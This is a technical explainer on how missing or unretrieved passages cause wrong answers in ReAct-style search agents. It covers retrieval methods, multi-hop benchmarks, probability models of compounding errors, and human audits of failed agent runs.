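# How Missing Passages Cause Wrong Answers in ReAct Search Agents

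## How a ReAct agent searches, and the ways a passage can be missing

A ReAct agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating written reasoning with calls to a tool, usually a search tool. Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in *ReAct* (2022) and formed its name from "reason" and "act". Researchers use such agents for open-domain question answering, the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of documents without being given the relevant ones. If the agent's searches never return a passage that the answer depends on, it can keep searching, abstain by replying "unknown", or risk a wrong answer by relying on whatever text it has.

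A passage can be missing because the collection doesn't contain it, the search program ranks it too low, or the agent never searched for it. Adding documents to the collection doesn't help if the agent searched for the wrong thing.

### The loop and its first tool

At each step the model receives a context, which at the start holds the question and some instructions. It writes a thought, for instance a plan for what to look up. A thought has no effect outside the model and brings back no new information, but it stays in the context and shapes what the model writes next. The model then writes an action. A program outside the model carries out the action and returns some text, the observation. All three join the context, and the next step starts from this longer record:

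context(t+1) = context(t) + thought + action + observation

The loop ends when the agent's action is to give a final answer. The full record of one run is called its trajectory. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues got this behaviour without training the model. They wrote six example trajectories by hand for their question-answering test and put them in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, which continued in the same format.

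Their agent had three actions for consulting Wikipedia. *Search* took the name of an entity and returned the first five sentences of its page, or a list of similar titles if there was no page with that name. *Lookup* took a string and returned the next sentence on the page that contained it, much like Ctrl+F in a browser. *Finish* submitted the answer. Yao and colleagues called this tool "significantly weaker than state-of-the-art lexical or neural retrievers", since it could mostly fetch only a small part of a page, and only by exact title. They chose it to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to find each page by reasoning. But empty or useless searches accounted for 23% of the failed runs they read.

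One of the hand-written trajectories shows how the steps depend on each other. The question is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, and asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. The trajectory begins with a search for the orogeny. The opening sentences do not mention an eastern sector, so a lookup of "eastern sector" follows and returns a sentence that names the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" finds a page about two different regions, and a search for "High Plains (United States)" returns the range, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The question doesn't mention the High Plains, so the agent has no reason to search for them until it has read the lookup result. Questions like this, whose answers depend on several linked facts, are called multi-hop questions.

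### What agents search with now

*CORE* (2026) describes deep research agents, which search for many steps before answering, as commonly following ReAct-style loops. But the search call now takes free text instead of a page title and returns the few passages or documents that rank highest.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models with a typical pair of tools. The first searches and returns five results, each with a document identifier, a score and a snippet of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The second opens a document and returns its full text. The agents relied heavily on the snippets. Depending on the model, the median run made 14 to 33 searches and opened one to three documents.

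Other set-ups return more or less text per search. The search action in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) returns up to ten titles and no text, so the agent must issue a read action to see a paragraph. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave their agents five titles with 500-character previews. The tool that Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025) used in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* returns one whole paragraph per search, so the agent reads everything it retrieves. When a search returns a list of titles, finding a document and reading it are separate decisions, and the agent can get either one wrong.

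### Corpus, retrievers and scores

The search tool returns passages from a collection of documents called the corpus. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a widely used corpus from English Wikipedia as it stood on 20 December 2018. They removed tables and lists and cut the rest into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) still used this corpus in *Search Engines Never Say No*. Because the text dates from 2018, no passage reports an event of 2019, and the agent cannot find one however well it searches.

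A retriever is a program that scores passages against a query and returns the k highest-scoring ones, called the top k. With k = 5, the agent does not see the passage ranked sixth for that query.

BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. For each query word w it adds

idf(w) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and idf(w) is a weight that grows as fewer passages in the corpus contain the word. The constant b controls the correction for long passages, and k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops counting. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the settings in both Karpukhin and colleagues' work and *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, a word that occurs ten times in a passage of average length adds only 1.74 times as much as a word that occurs once. Rarity matters more.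 In a query about the marriage of an abolitionist publisher, "abolitionist" will usually weigh more than "married".

A dense retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors are nearest the query's, whether or not they share words with it. In Karpukhin and colleagues' system, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. They give the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered in a passage about the actor Sala Baker, "best known for portraying the villain Sauron". BM25 finds no match for "bad guy" in that passage, but a dense retriever can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote while looking at the passage. It put a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 68.8% of questions, against 63.2% for the dense retriever. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected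 that BM25 benefited because people reused the passage's words in their questions, and that the dense retriever did worse because its training data came from only about 500 articles.

Recall is the share of required passages, meaning those that annotators marked as needed for the answer, that the agent's searches returned. If a question has two required passages and the agent retrieved one, recall is 50%. Some studies use the word differently. Murphy and colleagues report "answer support recall", the share of questions for which the correct answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text. An agent that found only the second of two required passages, where the answer appears, would get full credit on that measure but half credit on the usual one.

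Papers on these agents often score answers by exact match and F1. Exact match is 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually after capitals, punctuation and articles are cleaned up. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the agent's answer. If the reference is "1,800 to 7,000 ft" and the agent writes "1,800 to 7,000 feet", exact match is 0, but three of the four words match in each direction, so F1 is 0.75. The reply "unknown" scores 0 on both, and so can a confident wrong answer, so neither score shows whether an agent recognised that its evidence was missing.

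### The four test sets

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia. The researchers showed crowd workers pairs of opening paragraphs, asked them to write questions that needed both, and had them mark the sentences that determine the answer. Many pairs came from two articles connected by a hyperlink. For example, finding out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born means first identifying him as Thom Yorke and then looking up Yorke's birthday. Yorke is the bridge entity, which links one hop to the next. Other questions compare two things, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Both names are in the question, so an agent can search for either one from the start.

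In HotpotQA's "full wiki" setting, a system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, about 5.23 million. Each question is labelled with two paragraphs, but not every question needs both. Yang and colleagues checked by hand and judged 92.0% of the questions in the development set (the portion researchers use for tuning) to be truly multi-hop. For the rest, an agent could miss a labelled paragraph and still answer correctly.

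2WikiMultihopQA has longer chains. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) reports 167,454 training questions and 12,576 each for development and testing, with two to four hops and supporting facts in two to four paragraphs. MuSiQue questions also take two to four hops, and the data set marks the minimum supporting paragraphs needed to answer each one correctly. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) use these marks to decide whether a wrong answer lacked evidence. Both data sets were designed to exclude questions that a system can answer by a shortcut.

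Different studies search different corpora for these two sets. Murphy and colleagues pooled the paragraphs supplied with all the questions in a set and searched that pool. The pool contains every required passage by construction, and it has far fewer passages that could outrank the required ones than all of Wikipedia does.

BrowseComp-Plus uses whole web documents and much harder questions. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built it from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI researchers designed to be hard to answer even with access to the open web. BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and instructed it to list every clue in the question along with a web page that supports it. The model produced nothing usable for 124 questions, and at least one page failed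 to download for another 137, which left 1,005.

Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the results. They had to mark the span of text that justified each clue and confirm that the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If the evidence was insufficient, they searched the web themselves for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

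The annotators also labelled gold documents, which contain the final answer itself. The answer need not appear word for word. If a question asks how many publications an author has and the answer is 7, a web page that lists the seven publications is a gold document. To make the search hard, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google and added the results to the corpus as distractors. The corpus holds 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words. A question has on average 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are gold.

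Annotators confirmed that the BrowseComp-Plus corpus contains complete evidence for each question, so a gap in the corpus should not explain a failure. The corpus also never changes, which lets researchers swap one part of the system at a time. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with a dense retriever, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%.

### Five ways for a passage to go missing

Missing evidence means that at least one required passage never reached the agent. This can happen for five distinct reasons.

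| Kind of miss | Where the text is | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|---|
| Absent passage | Not in the corpus | No trace of it |
| Unreachable passage | In the corpus, but outside the top k for every query the agent could issue | No trace of it |
| Unasked passage | In the corpus, and in the top k for some query the agent never issued | No trace of it |
| Listed but never opened | Behind a title or preview in a result list | The title, and no call to open the document |
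| Cut off by truncation | In a returned document, past the point where the tool cuts it | Part of the document, without the needed sentences |

Researchers can count how often an agent sees the right document in its search results but doesn't open it. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions that each describe one scientific paper, which the agent has to identify. When the agent wrote its own keyword queries, the right paper appeared in a result list for 476 questions, but the agent tried to look inside it for only 191. Even among the 175 papers that first appeared in the top five results, the agent never looked inside 83. Their counts imply that the agent answered correctly on only 8 of the 285 questions where the right paper was listed but left unopened. Part of the link between opening the paper and answering correctly comes from the task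 itself, because an agent that suspects a paper is the answer will naturally open it before naming it. Pagadala and colleagues found the same pattern on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents often left a gold document unopened even when it was at the top of the list.

Truncation is easier to overlook, because the usual recall figure counts the document as found. The standard search tool of BrowseComp-Plus shows only the first 512 tokens of each document. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of questions, at least one gold document contains the answer within those tokens. For the other 13.5%, about 112 questions, the agent cannot see the answer in a gold document's snippet, however good the ranking is. Opening the document does not always help either. Pagadala and colleagues cut opened pages at 6,000 characters, which is less than a fifth of an average BrowseComp-Plus document. The 2022 tool also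 showed only the first five sentences of a page, but the agent could use *lookup* to get around this limit.

Absent, unreachable and unasked passages leave no trace. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" Frederick Douglass published the paper, and the expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. In their example, the agent searches for "The North Star, publisher, married" and settles on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it. It then uses its remaining searches to look up Nell's marriage.

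If the tool returns five passages per search, the agent may miss the passage about Douglass's marriage for any of three reasons. The corpus may not contain it, the retriever may rank it below fifth place for any query the agent might write, or the agent may not have tried a search that would have returned it at once, such as "Frederick Douglass wife". The agent's queries about Nell return the same passages in all three cases, because they wouldn't retrieve the Douglass passage even if the corpus contained it. The thoughts, actions, observations and wrong answer can therefore be identical word for word.

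To tell these situations apart, a researcher needs information from outside the trajectory. Checking the corpus shows whether the passage is absent. If it is present, the researcher can't easily tell whether it was unreachable or the agent just never issued a query that would retrieve it, because nobody can try every possible query. Wei and colleagues point out that if a changed agent retrieves the passage with the same retriever and corpus, the passage was reachable. If the changed agent also misses it, the passage may still have been reachable.

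Whether a passage is unreachable or merely unasked also depends on which queries the agent could have issued. A query that copied a passage word for word would almost always retrieve it, so if such queries count, hardly any passage is unreachable. The distinction is useful only for queries that an agent could plausibly compose from the question and what it has read so far. For example, BM25 fails to retrieve the Sala Baker passage when the query is "bad guy", but the passage is merely unasked for an agent that might think to try "villain".

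An agent would recover from more of these misses if the search tool reported them. The original Wikipedia tool reported when it couldn't find a page with the searched title. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" returns a notice that no such page could be found, with a list of similar titles, and the agent then picks the right one. The tool gave no warning when a page existed but lacked the needed fact.

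A ranking retriever gives no sign that a passage is missing, because it always returns the five passages with the highest scores. As Chandradevan and colleagues put it, a miss looks exactly like a hit. If someone deletes the right article from the corpus, the next-best passages move up and fill the list. The agent in the North Star example therefore sees five passages that mention the newspaper, its writers or a marriage, and nothing marks them as the wrong five. *Question's Gambit* (2026) warns its agent that BM25 rankings show which documents look relevant in their wording, and that a high top score is no evidence that a document contains the answer. The agent has to read the text to find out whether it does.

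## How one missing passage becomes a wrong answer

A missing passage causes most of its harm by misdirecting the agent's next query. The agent writes each query from the question and what it has read so far. If it never read the name of the bridge entity, or read a wrong name in its place, it searches for the wrong thing.

### The North Star run, round by round

To answer the North Star question, the agent must first identify the publisher, who is Frederick Douglass according to the benchmark, and then find Douglass's wife. Wei and colleagues print the failed run of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

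1. The agent searched for the keywords "The North Star, publisher, married". A top result mentioned William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper.
2. It opened passage 126, a biography of Nell, and found no answer there.
3. It searched for "William Cooper Nell, married, wife".
4. It opened another passage about a marriage, which was irrelevant.
5. It gave an answer that named Nell and a Sarah Jane Emery.

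The third step is decisive. The biography had not answered the question, so the agent had reason to doubt that it had the right person or the right passage. It kept the person and searched for more passages. After that, no search result could correct the mistake, because passages about Nell's family match a query about Nell's wife well but give no evidence on whether Nell was the right man. The biography of Douglass, which mentions his wife, was passage 127, the next one in the corpus.

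Allowing more searches would not have helped, because the agent stopped once it had an answer. The trace ends after five of the fifteen rounds that Wei and colleagues allowed, although they describe the agent as spending its remaining budget on Nell.

The benchmark's label is questionable, since some accounts list Nell as the newspaper's publisher from 1847 to 1851 and Douglass as its editor. But Nell married Frances Ann Ames, so the agent's answer is wrong either way. The agent probably took the name Emery from the irrelevant passage it opened in round four.

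A longer chain can go wrong in the same way. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that puts each intermediate answer into its next query. For one four-hop question, the correct chain is California, Samuel Brannan, Sacramento, and Rio Linda. The system got California right but then accepted Francis J. Banfield, a plausible answer that the evidence did not support. Its next searches led to New York City, and its final answer was New Jersey. The evidence it found on the last hop was consistent with New York, so nothing prompted it to go back.

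Checking each search separately would not expose this kind of error. *THOR* (2026) defines an "anchor shift rate", which measures how often the text retrieved for a hop fails to mention the entity that the hop's sub-question is about. If a search for Nell's wife returns passages about Nell, it passes this check because the passages mention Nell.

### Two runs with the original Wikipedia tool

Two runs in the appendix by Yao and colleagues show what their agent did when the tool reported that it had found no page.

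The first question is which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. A search for "San Marco" returned text about the district of Venice. The agent noted that San Marco is a district and searched for "About Time", but the tool found no page and no similar titles. The agent then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film, a claim that appeared in no observation, and concluded that San Marco came out first.

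That matched the reference answer, so the run earned full credit. Yao and colleagues classed it as a false positive, meaning a correct answer reached through made-up reasoning or facts. The agent had not found either game's release date. It got no warning that it had missed the page on the San Marco game, because a page with that title existed but covered something else. The statement about the film is true, so fact-checking it would not have caught the error. Since the question offers only two candidates, an agent that guesses will be right about half the time.

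The second question asks, in garbled English, about the tales of a goddess associated with Frigg. The agent searched for "goddess frigg". The tool found no such page but suggested five others, including "Frigg", and the agent decided to search for that instead. Yao and colleagues print the run only up to this point and list it among the failures caused by search. The suggestion fixed the wording of the query, but the agent still had to work out which associated goddess the question meant, and the suggested pages included both Freyja and Eir.

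### What the agent can do after a miss

| Response | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|
| Reformulate the query | New passages join the context. They help only if the new query is about the right thing. |
| Repeat a query | The same passages come back, and the agent has one step fewer. |
| Answer from memory | An unsupported statement joins the context, and later steps can build on it. |
| Borrow from an irrelevant passage | A wrong name or date joins the context and appears to have a source. |
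| Abstain | The run ends without a wrong answer, but usually scores zero. |

These responses often occur together. Another of Wei and colleagues' questions asks for the feast day of a city, which the agent must identify through a record label, a larger music company and that company's headquarters. The city is Santa Monica and the answer is May 4. The agent searched for "feast", "city" and "day" in the first round, before it knew which city to look for. It repeated similar searches for several rounds and opened the passage that names Santa Monica, the bridge entity, in round seven. But it never used the city's name in a query. It kept searching for feast days in general until round twelve, and in round thirteen it replied that the date was "not explicitly mentioned".

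An agent can also get stuck in a loop. Yao and colleagues found that their agent often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. If the corpus and retriever do not change, repeating a query returns the same list of passages, so the agent learns nothing new. When Wei and colleagues' modified agent repeats a query, it receives a notice and a list of the passages it has already retrieved.

Answering from memory is sometimes a good fallback. When the 2022 agent had not answered a HotpotQA question within seven steps, Yao and colleagues instead used the majority answer from 21 attempts in which the model reasoned without searching. Exact match rose from 27.4% for the agent alone to 35.1%, slightly above the 33.4% for the vote alone. In that design, the switch to memory is explicit. But in the About Time run, the remembered film appears in the record among facts the agent had looked up, and the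 agent reasons from it in the same way.

Borrowing is harder to spot, because the wrong detail does come from a retrieved page. One of Wei and colleagues' questions asks when the birthplace of the performer of *Ah Via Musicom* became the capital of a state, which a separate clue identifies as Texas. The performer is Eric Johnson, who was born in Austin, and the answer is 1839. The agent read passages that identified Johnson and Texas but not the city it needed. It mixed up related dates in Texas history and answered 1836.

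An agent can also be marked wrong for abstaining. Yao and colleagues tested their agent on FEVER, a set of claims that a system must mark as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, the agent looked up Soyuz and then the American program. It noted that neither result mentioned the other and chose "not enough info", but the expected label was "refutes".

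### Compounding over hops

Suppose a question has h hops and each hop succeeds with chance r. The chance that all of them succeed is

P(all hops succeed) = r^h

With r = 0.9, this gives 0.81 for two hops and 0.66 for four. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) extends the calculation to ten hops, where success falls to about 35%. It argues that depth only amplifies errors, and that the root cause is often an early ambiguity that made a single step unreliable. The North Star run fits that description, since it has only two hops and its trouble began with ambiguity about who counts as the publisher.

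The formula assumes that every hop has the same chance of success. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) starts from the general version:

P(all hops succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_h

Each p is the chance that a hop succeeds given that all earlier hops did. This product is exact even if the hops aren't independent. Replacing these conditional chances with average success rates measured separately for each hop can introduce errors.

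*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that on MuSiQue, the retrieved text contained the needed fact 68.5% of the time at the first hop but only 18.5% at the fourth, and attributes the decline to retrieval. If a hop could succeed only after all earlier ones had, with a 68.5% chance each time, the rate at the fourth hop would be 0.685⁴, or 22%. The measured rate is much closer to this than to the 68.5% expected if hops were independent and equally hard. But only four-hop questions have a fourth hop, and these may be harder from the start.

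Hops also aren't independent because questions differ in difficulty. *S²LMR* (2026) reports a test of a retriever that lacked information about the order of text chunks. The researchers supplied the correct earlier passages at each hop, so earlier mistakes could not affect later hops. The required passage still failed to score highest 66% of the time at the first hop, 53% at the second and 80% at the third. If the hops were independent, all three would succeed in 0.34 × 0.47 × 0.20, or about 3%, of cases, but the measured share was 8.5%. The samples were small, with 100 questions for the separate rates and 200 for the joint rate, but differences in difficulty would be expected to raise the joint rate in this way. For example, suppose half of all questions succeed at every hop and the other half have a 50% chance at each. The average rate is 75% per hop, which multiplied over four hops gives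 32%. The true figure is 53%, because the successes are concentrated in the same questions.

Some multi-hop questions do not form a chain. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) divides two-hop questions by whether the question already names the second entity. Comparison questions, such as the San Marco question, do name it, so missing one entity does not spoil the search for the other. But "What nationality is the director of Film X?" does not name the director, so the second search depends on the sentence in the first passage that states who directed the film. When Bacellar removed that sentence and used the rest of the passage to guide the second search, retrieval performance fell by 8.6 to 14.1 percentage points. An agent can therefore retrieve the right first passage and still miss the second because the tool cut off a single sentence.

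### Retries

An agent can try again after a failed search. If each query has chance p of returning the required passage, and the tries are independent, then m tries succeed with chance

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.3, one try succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of five tries succeeds 83% of the time. If the passage is absent or unreachable, p is zero, so every try fails for any m.

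Real retries are rarely independent. The second North Star query was new, but it repeated the first one's mistake. Suppose an agent is looking for the right entity on half of its questions, and each query on those has a 60% chance of success. On the other half, it is looking for the wrong entity and has no chance. The average chance per query is again 30%, so the formula gives 83% after five tries. The true figure is just under 50%, and more tries cannot raise it above 50% unless the agent reconsiders which entity it is looking for.

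### Limits on what a dense retriever can return

A passage in the corpus could still have a p of zero. BM25 scores a passage zero if it shares no words with the query. A dense retriever doesn't require shared words, but it encodes every text as a vector of fixed length, which limits the groups of passages it can return together.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a bound for vectors of length one. Take n passages and vectors with d numbers each. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages, some query scores all k above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. Then

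d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

An agent that reads five results at a time needs only small vectors to satisfy the bound. With γ = 0.1, the value Weller and colleagues use, and the 21 million passages of the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, the minimum is 34 numbers per vector. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever used 768. The minimum becomes large only when one query must return many passages. For ten million passages and k = 1,000, it is 4,257.

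A lower bound alone cannot show that 768 numbers are enough. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that, when every set of k passages in a corpus of n must be retrievable, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to reach the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only slowly with the size of the corpus.

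These results concern sets of passages, but an agent can retrieve the passages in a set with separate queries, such as searching for Douglass first and then for his wife. If all vectors have length one and no two passages share a vector, a query with the same vector as a passage always ranks that passage first. If the lengths differ, this can fail, because a passage whose vector is an average of others can never outscore all of them.

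Producing the right vector from the words of a query is harder. Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT, with 50,000 short texts about what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct texts. Leading dense retrievers struggled to reach 20% recall even when they could return 100 texts, while BM25 had a nearly perfect score. But BM25 depended on matching words, and its score on a 46-text version dropped by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms.

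Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two problems. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known correct documents to compute a good query vector for each question. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of their 20 data sets. The models that turn actual questions into vectors rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. Further training did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a data set whose questions share few words with the relevant documents, a trained model reached 98% recall on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones.

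The 95% is an upper bound that no real system can count on reaching, since Wikum and colleagues needed the answers to find those vectors. They also prove that for one artificial task, a small network could encode every query perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary questions are like this task, so the measurements matter more for search agents. They suggest that a passage can be retrievable with some vector but not with the queries an agent is likely to write. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports such "blind spots" for particular entities in off-the-shelf dense retrievers, and finds them regular enough to predict.

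### From missing evidence to accuracy

A miss does not always produce a wrong answer, and complete evidence does not guarantee a right one. Let s be the chance that the agent retrieves all the required passages, a its accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it does not. Then

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

For example, with s = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, accuracy is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The value of b can be above zero because the model may remember the answer, guess between two options, or not need one of the labelled passages.

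If better retrieval raised s to 0.8 and left a and b unchanged, accuracy would rise by 0.2 × (a − b), to 0.68. Assuming that a and b stay unchanged usually overstates the gain. As *π-CoT* (2025) notes in its error analysis, retrieval success is not randomly assigned. Questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easy to answer. If so, the difference between a and b reflects question difficulty as well as the effect of the evidence, and accuracy on questions whose evidence is newly retrieved may be lower than the old a.

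Accuracy also hides abstentions. Let u be the share of missing-evidence runs in which the agent abstains. The share of all questions with a wrong answer is then

wrong answers = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × (1 − b − u)

In the example, an agent that never abstains is wrong on 44% of questions. If it abstains in half of the runs with missing evidence, and only where it would have been wrong, its error rate falls to 24% and its accuracy stays at 56%.

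To abstain at the right time, a system must detect missing evidence without seeing the labels. In *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) used the retriever's scores to try to predict when evidence was missing. The tests used fixed retrieval systems, not agents that choose their own searches. On MuSiQue, one of these systems retrieved an average of 81% of the required passages in its top five results, but retrieved all of them for only 60.5% of the test questions.

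Bacellar proves that abstaining based on a signal can beat abstaining at random if and only if the signal carries information about whether retrieval succeeded. The theorem nearly restates what prediction means, so the experiments are the more important evidence. The predictor combines up to nine simple measurements, such as the highest score, the gap between the top two passages and the length of the question. When the system answered only the half of the questions it rated safest, the share of answered questions with incomplete evidence fell from 39.5% to 20.6%. The scores in a ranked list hold some statistical information about whether a passage is missing, even though the list gives no explicit warning.

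Bacellar also argues that failures are much harder to predict in a simpler system that uses dense retrieval alone, but the reported numbers only partly support this. On a summary measure of success across all levels of abstention, the predictor beat random abstention by 0.19 for the simpler system and 0.21 for the other.

A threshold that works on one set of questions may not work on another. When Bacellar chose the threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the share with incomplete evidence exceeded the target in 56% to 67% of random splits. A stricter method reduced that to between 4% and 7% of splits, but with a target of at most 20% incomplete evidence, the system answered only 9% of the questions on average.

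## Failed runs read by people

Researchers can estimate how often missing evidence causes wrong answers by reading failed runs and deciding what went wrong in each. By following the agent's thoughts, they can spot a bad decision that no score would show. But several things often go wrong in the same run, so each study needs a rule for choosing one cause, and that rule strongly affects how often researchers attribute the failure to missing evidence.

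### The first count, on HotpotQA

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but cannot search. ReAct did slightly worse on HotpotQA, with an exact match of 27.4% against 29.4%, and better on FEVER, with an accuracy of 60.9% against 56.3%. To understand how the methods differ, they drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs at random for each one and labelled all 200 by hand. The failed runs divided as follows:

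| Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing, or nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Made-up reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the reference exactly | 29% | 28% |

If the answers in the last row were right, search errors account for about a third of ReAct's actual failures. The shares of 47%, 23% and 29% are approximate, because exact shares of 50 runs would be even percentages.

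Search errors and reasoning errors are also hard to separate. Yao and colleagues counted repetitive loops as reasoning errors because the agent failed to work out what to do next. They suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. But they also observed that an uninformative search derails the agent's reasoning and makes it hard for the agent to recover. A loop that starts after a useless search result therefore fits both labels. They did not report how many loops there were or what came before them, so a failed search could have started anywhere from 23% to 70% of the failures.

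Their example of a reasoning error has the same problem. The question names nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The agent searched for the first name on the list, Harvey Fierstein, learned that he is an actor, playwright and screenwriter, and went on to the second name. The printed part of the run contains no search for *Hairspray*. Failing to search for it was poor reasoning, and it also left the agent without the cast list. When an agent never searches for a passage it needs, the failure is usually both a reasoning error and a case of missing evidence.

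An answer judged "right" can still follow a failed search. One question asks for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. The agent looked up Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli", while the reference answer was "Israel-American". Yao and colleagues classified this as label ambiguity. But economists usually credit the game to Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, so the agent seems to have looked up the wrong man.

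### SearchAuditBench

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) read failed runs on a much larger scale. They ran eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions from five benchmarks, including BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Four of the models were large and general, and four were smaller and specialised for research. Each agent could search the web and open pages. Their data set, SearchAuditBench, contains 1,243 failed runs averaging 36.7 tool calls each. Annotators assigned each run a single root cause from a list of six and marked the message where the decisive error occurred. In the last column, 0% is the first message of a run and 100% is the last.

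| Root cause | What the agent did | Share of failures | Median position of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Compared, dropped or updated possible answers badly | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | Never searched for or opened the evidence it needed | 22.8% | 40% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a source without checking it | 16.5% | 59% |
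| Entity–relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, thing or date | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | Answered without evidence, and no other cause fits | 3.0% | 100% |

When a run contained several errors, the annotators counted only the earliest one whose correction would have made the right answer possible again. That error had to be in a message the agent wrote, not in a search result. A missing passage therefore counts as a coverage gap only if failing to look for it was that error.

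One BrowseComp question asks for a person's surname and gives several clues, including that social media users mocked the person as ugly. An early search returned a crossword-solver page that mentioned a South Sudanese economist. The agent then searched for South Sudanese economists and settled on Peter Biar Ajak, but the reference answer is Chikwe. The annotator labeled the error unverified source reliance and placed it at the agent's second turn. The agent never looks for anyone else in the turns that Liang and colleagues print, so it probably never read a page about the right person, but the run still doesn't count as a coverage gap.

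The North Star run would be just as hard to classify. The agent trusted a search result without checking it, treated a writer as the publisher, and never searched for Douglass, so three of the six causes fit.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) applies a different rule to five failed runs that its authors traced by hand. It counts three as retrieval failures because no page labelled as containing the answer appeared in the search results, regardless of what the agent did afterwards. The authors chose the runs as illustrations, so three out of five is not an estimate of how common such failures are.

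Liang and colleagues conclude from the 22.8% that most failures are not retrieval failures. But they also report that the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of failed runs. Some agents in the other 75% will have had the evidence in another form, such as a list of items to count, so that figure doesn't measure how often evidence was missing. Neither does the 22.8%, which counts only the runs in which the agent's failure to look came first. Even among the runs labelled candidate mismanagement, 64.4% never retrieved the answer word for word.

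Two smaller audits also found many errors after an agent had reached relevant material. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests agents on questions set in Korean contexts, describes an agent that chose a plausible song from the wrong drama's soundtrack. *SGR-Bench* (2026) uses specialised websites whose results depend on filters and menus. In 37.2% of the 156 failed runs it analysed, the agent went outside the question's scope, for instance to the wrong reporting period. These agents had found a relevant website, but the rows they needed may never have been on the page.

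After the decisive error, the agents in SearchAuditBench made a mean of 16.7 further tool calls, or 45.4% of all their calls. None of these runs recovered, because Liang and colleagues excluded runs that ended with a right answer.

### Coverage gaps and the amount of searching

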